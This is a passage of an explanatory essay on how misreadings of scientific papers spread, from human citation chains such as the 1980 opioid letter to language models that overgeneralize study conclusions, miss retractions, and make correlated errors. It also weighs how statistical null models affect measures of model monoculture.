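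The second case looks very similar to the misreading of the blood-pressure trial. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about hospital patients. Among the 11,882 who had received at least one narcotic, they found four well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. The letter did not cover people who take opioids at home for months or years.

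Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of the letter, compared with a median of 11 for other letters the journal published at around the same time. In 439 (72%), the citing authors used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and in 491 (81%) they didn't mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* quotes a 1998 claim that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". Authors writing in 2014 gave the letter's figures correctly, four cases in 11,882 patients, but still took them to show that medical opioid addiction in general is very rare.

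Copying probably explains some of this agreement, but people could also have made the same mistake independently. The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", omits that the patients were in hospital, although the text mentions it twice. People who read only the title would all miss this condition, even if they never copied one another. There was also a commercial push, and citations rose sharply after the painkiller OxyContin came onto the market in the mid-1990s. In 2007 its manufacturer and three executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

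Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis, though the Association of Health Care Journalists cautions that much of the blame placed on the letter is supposition. Favourable citations have since become much less common, but the correction took decades and hasn't been entirely accurate. *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain*, a more recent review, calls the letter a significant catalyst of the crisis and a "brief opinion paper", although Porter and Jick were reporting counts from hospital files.

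In the third case, the journal *Chest* published a correction that most people missed. A 2005 trial there seemed to show that a diet rich in omega-3 fatty acids reduces inflammation in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which makes it hard to breathe. The journal retracted the trial in 2008 because one of its authors had falsified data. Between 2009 and 2019, at least 112 more publications cited it, and 107 of them (96%) did not mention the retraction. One small group of researchers wrote three of the five that did.

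The faked results also spread indirectly. Of 152 later works that cited publications describing the trial, 23 may have passed on its findings, and 18 of those drew on a single review from 2012. Checking the reference list of such a work for retracted papers might find none, because the work may not cite the trial itself.

Many of the 107 authors may have described the trial accurately but missed its retraction. The tools they used to find papers were a common cause of this error. In 2020, a search for the trial's title listed the retraction notice above the trial on only four of twelve common platforms. On one large publisher's site, the notice was number 82 of 194 results.

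Researchers seem more likely to cite a flawed paper critically when it is notorious. Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, examined 1,153 works citing the fraudulent 1998 paper that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. Most of the citations were negative, but many authors who cited the paper after its retraction in 2010 didn't mention the retraction.

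### Copying one another and copying one source

Human misreadings are far from independent. But copying one another is different from copying a single source, and a simple calculation shows how much the difference can matter.

Suppose that 80% of the people who cite a paper copy their account of it, in line with the misprint estimates, and that the other 20% read it and make independent errors. In one community, each copier picks an earlier citer at random and repeats what that person wrote. In the other, every copier uses the same language model, whose error is typically as large as a person's. If nobody introduces new errors while copying, the effective number of readers is roughly:

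| People citing the paper | Copying one another | Copying one model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 1.6 |

When people copy one another, two of them share an error only if their accounts go back to the same original reader. One newcomer in five starts a new chain, so the chance of this falls as the community grows, from about 27% among 100 people to 5% among 10,000. If the other four in five all copy one model instead, the chance that any two people both used it is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, however large the community is, so the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.64, or about 1.6.

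Even in the human column, ten thousand citers count for only about twenty-one independent readers. That figure is probably too high, because copying in Greenberg's network centred on four reviews, not on authors picked at random, and people who read the original may all be misled by the same title. The comparison makes models look worse than they are if they read more accurately than people do, or if readers use several models that make different mistakes. It makes them look better than they are if they tend to err in one direction, for example by overgeneralizing, because the effective number of readers does not reflect a constant bias.

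Chains of citations also grow slowly. The opioid letter gathered its 608 citations over 37 years, and at any point a reader could have gone back to its five sentences. A model can give the same faulty account of a new trial to thousands of people in its first week, including people in fields that never cite one another. But the model's supplier may be able to fix an error for all future readers at once, which nobody could do for the omega-3 trial.

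But somebody has to discover the error first, and citations make that easier. Greenberg could identify the four reviews because authors had listed them in their references. If two scientists ask the same model about the blood-pressure trial and both leave out the kidney disease, each will probably cite the original report. An investigator would see two authors who had apparently read the same paper and independently reached the same conclusion.

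It can also be hard to trace where human authors learned about a paper. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* deals with authors who learn about a paper from an intermediary but cite only the original. The intermediary is at least a published document, so investigators can look for it by comparing texts and reference lists. They can't do this with a summary from a private chat with an AI model unless the user discloses it. If the model invents a reference, other people can recognize it wherever it appears, as they can a repeated misprint, but they have no such clue when the model attaches a correct reference to an overbroad claim.

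## Do language models misread papers in a consistent direction?

An overbroad claim with a correct reference is hard to spot, and it would be harder if every reader had taken it from the same model. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two people who ask for a summary of the same paper get different texts. If an error appears in only some summaries, readers of the others can correct it, but an error that appears in nearly all of them reaches almost everyone.

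The direction of a model's errors also matters across papers. Someone who reads fifty summaries with random errors will think some treatments work more widely than the studies show, and others less widely. But if nearly every error makes a conclusion broader, the reader will overestimate how widely treatments work in general, and everyone else who uses the model will share that bias.

### A test of 4,900 summaries

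The most detailed evidence on the direction of misreadings comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). The study covered ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and LLaMA, but not Gemini. Its dataset has 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts and 600 summaries of 100 full articles. Half of the abstracts came from leading medical journals, such as *The Lancet*, and half from multidisciplinary journals, such as *Nature*. The full articles all reported clinical studies.

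Two experts then labelled the conclusions of every original and summary as restricted or generalized. A conclusion counted as generalized if it had any of three features:

- It was a generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" or "75%". An example is "parental warmth is protective".
- It described the results in the present tense. "The treatment is effective" is broader than "the treatment was effective in this study".
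- It recommended an action, such as prescribing a therapy, where the original only described a finding.

A third researcher, who didn't know the source of each summary, labelled 100 of the texts independently and largely agreed.

One of the originals, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, concluded that 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week over 26 weeks "was superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control" in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking metformin or insulin. In LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary, dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease. The summary omits the dose, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and adds a claim of safety that was not in the original conclusion.

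Across all models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. To tell a lean from random error, however, we also need to know how often models made broad conclusions narrower. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had restricted conclusions that a summary could broaden, and 20 had generalized conclusions that it could narrow. The six newer models did this:

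| Model | Broadened (of 80) | Narrowed (of 20) | Broadened when asked to avoid inaccuracies (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 8 |

ChatGPT-4o broadened 60% of the conclusions it could have broadened and narrowed only 15% of those it could have narrowed, a clear lean toward broadening. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were 18% and 15%, about what random errors would produce. The narrowing rates are rough because they rest on only twenty abstracts. The study's most quoted figure, 73%, is LLaMA's broadening rate across all 100 abstracts, so LLaMA broadened 73 of the 80 conclusions it could have.

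Not every model tended to overgeneralize. Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models generalized significantly more than the original abstracts did, and that none of the three Claude models did. The line between the two groups is not sharp. ChatGPT-4.5 is among the six and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not, although their summaries of the medical abstracts contained 41 and 40 generalized conclusions, respectively. Neither model's result passes the stricter threshold that Peters and Chin-Yee set to allow for multiple tests.

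Instructing the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. DeepSeek broadened 67 conclusions with the instruction, up from 29 without it, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee guess, but have not tested, that the instruction might backfire in the way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant does. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference.

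Lowering the temperature worked better. This setting controls how random a model's word choices are, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most likely word. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. Many chatbot websites don't let users change the temperature, so this is mainly an option for people who can program or use specialized platforms.

The temperature result also suggests that chance plays a part in the broadening, because a temperature of 0 would preserve the broad wording if it were always the most likely. Peters and Chin-Yee got similar overall rates when they repeated some of the tests, but we can't tell from these rates whether a model broadened the same abstracts each time. That affects whether people who use the same model get the same error. If ten people each ask ChatGPT-4o to summarize the same restricted abstract and chance alone decides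 the outcome, about four of them should get a suitably restricted conclusion. If the outcome depends entirely on the abstract, either all ten will get one or none will.

### Comparing models with experts

For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which keeps doctors up to date with research. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions. The models' summaries were significantly more likely to contain them than either the articles or the experts' summaries, with an odds ratio of 4.85 compared with the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

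The 4.85 figure is a ratio of odds, so the common description "nearly five times as likely" overstates the difference in probability. If 20% of the experts' summaries had generalized conclusions, the odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives a probability of about 55%, which is less than three times as high. The figure also combines very different results from only three models. The odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when the researchers used it through an API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

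The comparison also doesn't show that models misread papers more often than scientists in general do. *Journal Watch* writers are specialists writing for other specialists, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might exaggerate more. In citation studies, scientists who cite a paper in passing get it wrong about one time in six, but those studies count every kind of error, so the rates aren't comparable.

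### Were the originals unusually cautious?

In the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that both baselines are unusually restrained. Abstracts in elite medical journals are brief and cautious by design, while readers expect some interpretation in a summary. Grawitch argues that the study measures faithfulness to a text's wording and does not separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

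Some of the study's examples support this. In one trial, patients who took aspirin after hip or knee surgery had more blood clots than those who took enoxaparin. LLaMA summarized the trial as suggesting that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots. The study counted this as an overgeneralization, but few doctors would call it a misreading. In another example, the main change is from "was associated" to "is associated". For the four older models, the number of newly generalized summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense, so tense probably had a large influence on the results.

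Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts had generalized conclusions, compared with 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary ones. When the four older models summarized the multidisciplinary abstracts, the number with generalized conclusions stayed between 83 and 91, so almost all their net broadening was in medicine. The multidisciplinary abstracts left little room for broadening, but these models may also write in much the same broad style whatever they summarize, in which case they distort careful papers most.

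Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original texts to test whether the summaries were faithful. They did not judge whether any conclusion was justified. They argue that researchers may have avoided a broader claim because they lacked the evidence for it, and that someone who asks only for a summary should get what the text claims. This is a reasonable standard for a summary, but the resulting rates do not measure misreading, because a study may support a broader conclusion than its abstract states.

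Grawitch adds that discussion sections routinely go further than abstracts. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) found little sign of this. Thelwall had an OpenAI model rate how strongly different sections of articles in eight journals claimed the main result. The discussion made the weakest claims in six of the journals, and the sections were similar in the other two, which covered the humanities and social science. The ratings come from a single model and measure how strong the claims are, not how broad they are. If the ratings are accurate, a model that can read only the abstract starts from an overconfident text.

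*Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) compared very short summaries by five models with researchers' own summaries of the same biomedical papers. On average, 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33–40% for the models. The models therefore stayed closer to the abstract's wording, but a summary can do that and still be too broad. For example, it might change "was" to "is", which adds only one new word, or leave out "with kidney disease", which adds none.

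### Do newer models still do this?

All ten models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the summary test on the models of 2026. In the study, newer models tended to overgeneralize more than older ones. One possible reason is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer answers that sound confident and widely useful. Chin-Yee also says in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that models may learn to overgeneralize from the papers they train on. Both explanations could apply to current models, but they don't show that those models still overgeneralize.

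Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the effect. This was an informal check on one article, by Peters and Chin-Yee.

A more systematic study of somewhat newer models points the other way, although it tested ratings rather than summaries. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how widely one-sentence research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Compared with laypeople's ratings of generic conclusions, psychologists' were about 0.3 points lower and biomedical researchers' about 0.5 lower, while ChatGPT-5's were about 0.25 higher and DeepSeek's about 0.5 higher.

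Peters and colleagues also asked models and people for the best way to report a typical positive result. ChatGPT-5 chose "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, while 6% of people did. DeepSeek and most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". A model that rates a finding as widely applicable won't necessarily broaden it when summarizing a paper, but ChatGPT-5's preferred wording is what the earlier study counted as a generic.

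### Losing track of who took part

The error in the blood-pressure example is an omission, and omitting who took part in a study usually makes its conclusion broader. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) tested whether models omit participants' ages. They used 44 systematic reviews (reviews that gather all the studies on a question by an explicit method), each about children, adults or older adults. They gave three models the abstracts of the studies behind each review and asked them to write an abstract for the review. They then counted how many of the age descriptions in the published review's abstract also appeared in the model's version.

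| Model | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |

The models lost the most information about adults, mainly because of Longformer, an older model for long scientific documents. The study included only 14 reviews of adults, and all three models are small or old by current standards. All three kept more than 90% of the descriptions of older adults, so a summary of the blood-pressure trial might well mention that the men were over sixty-five, but the study did not test whether it would mention their kidneys.

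The omissions also look less systematic than the changes of tense. Aghaebe and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in which descriptions the models kept. Naming the age group in the prompt lowered GPT-4.1 Nano's score for adults from 81% to 62% but raised Qwen's from 78% to 93%. Qwen also inserted more groups that the published abstract did not mention. These errors could badly mislead individual readers, but would probably mislead different readers in different ways.

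### Which papers models choose

A model can also mislead readers about a literature through its selection of papers. If it omits the one trial that found no effect in young women, readers would get the wrong idea even if it described every other trial perfectly.

*Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that began with 280 papers on how food systems change. The researchers and a language model each selected the papers they considered best, and the selections overlapped by only 20%. The same model then wrote a review from each selection. The review based on its own choices was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' choices was critical and paid attention to power, although nobody had asked for either slant. The experiment covered one topic and one model, and the researchers were comparing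 their own selection with the model's. Two groups of researchers might also have chosen quite different papers.

Larger studies suggest that models favour papers that are already famous. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real references that ten models produced had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for the typical paper in the same fields. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because human authors also prefer well-known papers.

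In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models with human authors. They took 1,746 papers on language technology, removed sentences containing citations, and had six models fill each gap with a new sentence and real references. For the same kind of citation, the models chose papers that had been cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as the ones the human authors chose.

The models also disagreed with other papers less often. About 19% of the human sentences contrasted the cited work with the author's own or disputed it, compared with 11–17% of the models' sentences. The models replaced a critical sentence with a supportive one 12.5–31% of the time, but replaced a supportive sentence with a critical one only 4–8% of the time. The task may exaggerate this lean toward support, because the model is given only the paper's title, the section heading and the sentences on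 either side of the gap, which often don't show that the author disagreed with someone. A scientist who asks a model to draft a paragraph would normally supply more information.

Models could favour famous papers simply because they see them more often in training. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the influence of fame by using 120 papers on one machine-learning technique, none of them obscure or extremely well known, and hiding their citation counts, journals and real authors. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each saw random sets of thirty titles and abstracts and could cite at most ten from each set.

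The twelve most-cited papers received 23–30% of the citations, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although it had been shown each of them about thirty times. Models from different companies largely favoured the same papers. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration.

Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no such preference, and their choices were close to random. But one of them did most of the work, and careless choices would also look random. The models may have recognized some papers from their titles, or they may share a view of what a good abstract looks like. Alemohammad and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The experiment does not show that the neglected papers were better, but a community that relied on these models would keep overlooking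 the same papers.

### Retracted papers

Retractions offer a cleaner test of direction, because a paper's status is a matter of record. A model can either miss a retraction or report one that never happened. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. The models had no internet access, but journals had retracted all of the papers well before the models' training ended. The models failed to identify 82–88% of the papers as retracted. In about 49,000 clear answers about papers that were not retracted, they wrongly said that a paper had been retracted only 55 times.

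The three models also tended to miss the same retractions. All three missed the same 125 of the 161, when about 98 would be expected if their errors were independent. Many of their explanations were that nothing in the title or abstract mentioned a retraction, so the models may have relied on the text they were given even when their training data included news of the retraction.

This error barely varies from one use to the next. In an earlier study by Thelwall's group, *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns* (2025), ChatGPT 4o-mini assessed the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers thirty times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, so thirty readers who each asked separately about the same paper could not have corrected one another by comparing reports.

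Tools that can search the web should do better, and some do. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) asked nine free tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, including whether and why it had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools designed for research did so for none. When asked for an overview of a topic, the tools presented the retracted article without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases. The marking was strict, since calling a paper "controversial" counted as wrong, and the tests date from mid-2025.

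Human authors also did poorly, as 96% of the later publications that cited the retracted omega-3 trial did not mention its retraction. Models also differ widely from one another. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three models on 93 questions, each based on a retracted paper about stem cells. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. DeepSeek may have repeated so few retracted results because it couldn't find the papers, rather than because it knew to avoid them. ChatGPT was the best of the three at identifying which paper a question came from.

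## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Someone who doubts ChatGPT's summary of the blood-pressure trial can ask Claude or Gemini for another. The second summary is a useful check only if the second model tends to be right where the first is wrong. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many people rely on the same model, or on different models that behave alike.

Studies of how models handle papers give mixed hints. The three models that Thelwall asked about retracted papers mostly missed the same retractions. But in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened at least 57 medical conclusions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Researchers have compared far more models on multiple-choice tests, where it is easy to tell whether two wrong answers are the same.

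### Agreement when both models are wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Counting all agreement would be misleading, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, they will give the same answer at least 80% of the time, even if they never make the same mistake.

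When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. If they chose at random among three wrong options, they would match about 33% of the time. On HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs of models matched on an average of 60% of the questions both got wrong, across 71 models and 14,042 questions. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Pairs there matched on 42% of their shared failures, compared with 13% expected by chance. Almost every pair on both leaderboards matched more often than chance would predict.

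Models had more errors in common if they came from the same company, were of similar size or shared an architecture (the basic design of the network). On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Accurate models also agreed more with one another, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement between two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

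Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, uses all the questions and subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions. Both will be wrong on 4%, and on a third of those, or 1.3% of all questions, they will pick the same wrong option. Chance agreement is therefore about 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their score is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version of the measure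 also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models whose probabilities barely differ don't count as completely disagreeing.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups tended to make more similar mistakes. Accurate models make fewer mistakes, but when one is wrong, a second accurate model is more likely to repeat its error.

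### Models as judges and recruiters

Both teams tested what happens when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had one model judge others, using its own answers as the answer key. The judge marked a wrong answer correct if it had made the same mistake, so judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. Judges underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong whenever they had got the question wrong themselves.

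Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for the accuracy of the models being marked. For example, the largest of three Qwen judges rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. A scientist who asks one model to check another's summary of a trial could run into the same problem.

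Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, a common example in research on algorithmic monoculture. They had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and assumed each firm would interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, all would interview the same quarter and 75% would get none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the shared rejections weren't necessarily errors.

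In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and the researchers compared the hires with their own ratings of the applicants. Firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but they were also more accurate, which outweighed the similarity.

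### How many models is a panel worth?

The formula for the effective number of readers shows how much a reader gains by asking several models, if we know how strongly the models' errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured this correlation for forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and the two pairs that included Gemini had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77 across the three pairs.

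With three models and an error correlation of 0.77, the effective number of independent models is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 (Spiro gives about 1.3). Spiro concludes that the models act as "a single oracle with noise" and notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

This conclusion goes too far, because both errors are measured against the same outcome. Two ideal forecasters who know the true probability of every event would have errors with a correlation of 1, even though neither misjudged anything. If the probability is 70%, both are off by −0.3 when the event happens and by 0.7 when it doesn't.

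Forecasters' errors can correlate strongly even when their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people forecast a long series of coin tosses, and their forecasts scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.2², or 0.04. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and enters both people's errors, so the errors correlate at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. This is higher than the 0.77 Spiro found for the models, so that figure alone can't show that the models share misjudgements. The effective number of 1.2 has the same problem.

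The comparison with people may not be fair either. Spiro takes the human range from research published in 2014, a year before Metaculus was founded, so it can't come from the same questions. A fairer test would calculate the correlation between individual Metaculus forecasters in the same way.

Another of Spiro's results is better evidence of a shared bias. On average, GPT-4o's forecasts were 12 percentage points too high, Claude's were 7 points too high and Gemini's 14. An ideal forecaster's errors would average close to zero over hundreds of questions, so all three models tended to overestimate how likely events were. Some of the questions had been settled before the models were trained, but knowing the answers should have made this bias smaller.

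*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) has a similar problem. It estimates that five models sorting software packages were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations. The calculation compares how much the number of "yes" votes varied between packages with how much it would vary if every vote were an independent draw with the same chance of a "yes". But the number should vary more than that, because some packages contain cryptography and others don't. Five models that made no mistakes would always agree, and the calculation would count them as one evaluation.

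*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a more convincing estimate, from questions that ask for a rough number. It measured whether models erred on the same items in the same direction, after adjusting for a general trend linked to the size of the quantity. The error correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same small model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Asking a different model therefore helps more than asking the same one again, but further answers soon add little, because at a correlation of 0.59, thirty answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families.

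For yes-or-no judgements, it is possible to avoid the problem with outcomes by looking only at false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, did this with 15 models that anyone can download. They measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, which depends on each model's error rate and on rho, the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, both will accept:

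0.1 × 0.1 + rho × 0.1 × 0.9

If two models are each wrong on 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of false claims, so the second model would repeat one in ten of the first model's errors. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues found for the models' written answers, both would be wrong on about 3.3%, and the second would repeat about one in three of the first model's errors. The second model still catches most of the errors, but a reader who assumed independent errors would be overconfident when the models agreed.

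Choosing a model from another family did little to reduce how often both models accepted a false claim. Gorbett and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, this rate was slightly higher for models from different families. Differences in accuracy between the models mattered more than which family they came from.

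The models in Spiro's study are now old, and AI forecasting has improved rapidly since. In spring 2025, a team of bots built on language models trailed a team of professional forecasters by 20 points per question in a Metaculus contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the ten best bots were only 0.26 points behind ten professionals, a statistical tie. The organization that runs ForecastBench, another comparison of AI and human forecasters, concluded in July 2026 that AI models had likely matched the best human forecasters.

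These results don't show whether the bots' remaining errors are independent. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest finished 12 points behind the professionals, far worse than a team of only the ten best. Correlated errors would limit the gain from adding bots, but the extra bots may simply have been worse forecasters.

### What would independent models look like?

To say that models agree too much, we need to know how much they would agree if they were independent. The assumption used to calculate this is called a null model. Kim and colleagues assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, and Goel and colleagues assume that every question is equally hard, but neither assumption is realistic.

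If people are asked to pick the capital of Australia from Canberra, Sydney, Perth and Darwin, most who get it wrong will say Sydney. If Sydney attracts three-quarters of the wrong answers and the rest are evenly divided, two people who are both wrong will choose the same answer 59% of the time, even if they answer independently. This is almost exactly the rate of agreement between models that Kim and colleagues found on HELM.

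Differences in question difficulty can inflate CAPA in a similar way. Suppose two models get all the easy questions right and 60% of the hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Each model's overall accuracy is 80%, as in the earlier example. Even if their errors on the hard questions are independent, they agree on about 71% of all questions rather than the expected 65%, which gives a score of about 0.15 instead of 0.

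Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, repeated the analysis with a null model that allows for difficulty. Nikhil Garg is also an author of Kim and colleagues' study, so this is partly a researcher's criticism of his own earlier work. The new null model comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams. It gives the probability of a correct response as:

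Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the ability of the model taking the test, d sets how easy the item is, and a sets how much ability matters for that item. Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so their null model could account for Sydney being more tempting than Darwin.

They estimated these quantities from the leaderboard data and subtracted the predicted probability from each actual result (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). Excess agreement would mean that two models still tended to do better or worse than predicted on the same items. When the null model treated all items as equally difficult, the remaining correlations were mostly strong and positive. When it allowed difficulty to vary, most shrank sharply and some became slightly negative.

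Goel and colleagues had decided that difficulty was not a significant confounder, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The two findings are compatible, because Goel and colleagues asked whether hard questions could explain why more accurate models were more alike, while Jo and colleagues asked how much of the overall agreement would remain under a null model in which models already tend to fail on the same questions.

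#### How a monoculture can hide

Nobody knows the true difficulty of the questions, so Jo and colleagues had to estimate it from the answers of the same models whose similarity they wanted to measure. If every model in the data fails a question, the analysis counts it as hard, but the researchers can't tell whether other models would also fail it.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by first analyzing only OpenAI's models. They found almost no excess agreement among them, even though these models presumably have a lot in common. As they added models from other companies, some questions that had looked impossible turned out to be hard only for OpenAI's models, and the correlations between those models appeared.

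The same result held for much simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty programs that all used the same method appeared independent until the comparison included other kinds of program. A monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when every program being compared belongs to it.

Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly the AI models agree, there is a null model under which they are independent. Suppose three AI models always succeed or fail together, and they fail on 10% of questions. We can divide the questions into a type that every model is certain to get right and a type that every model is certain to get wrong. Once we know a question's type, one model's result doesn't help us predict the others', so by definition they are independent. More complicated patterns need more types, but m models never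 need more than 2ᵐ, one for each possible combination of right and wrong answers.

A rich enough null model can explain away any agreement. The theorem undermines the idea of a single correct measure of excess agreement, because any figure depends on what the researcher treats as normal. But it does not make the three models any more useful as checks on one another, because they still fail together on one question in ten.

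Suppose every model misses the kidney disease because it appears only in a table on page six. Under item response theory, this would count as a hard paper and the models would show no excess agreement, but a reader who consulted three models would still get three wrong summaries. Dietrich and Spiekermann made a similar point that voters can be independent once we allow for misleading evidence and still nearly all be wrong. The important figure for a reader is how often a second model is wrong when the first is wrong, whatever the reason.

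The choice of null model matters more for finding the cause of shared errors. If a paper would mislead any reader, switching to another model won't help much, and a community of human readers might have made the same mistake. But if models fail because they were trained alike, a model built differently might succeed. These analyses define difficulty by how models perform, so a question that nearly every human expert would get right could count as hard because all the models in the data fail it.

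#### Evidence that survives a better null model

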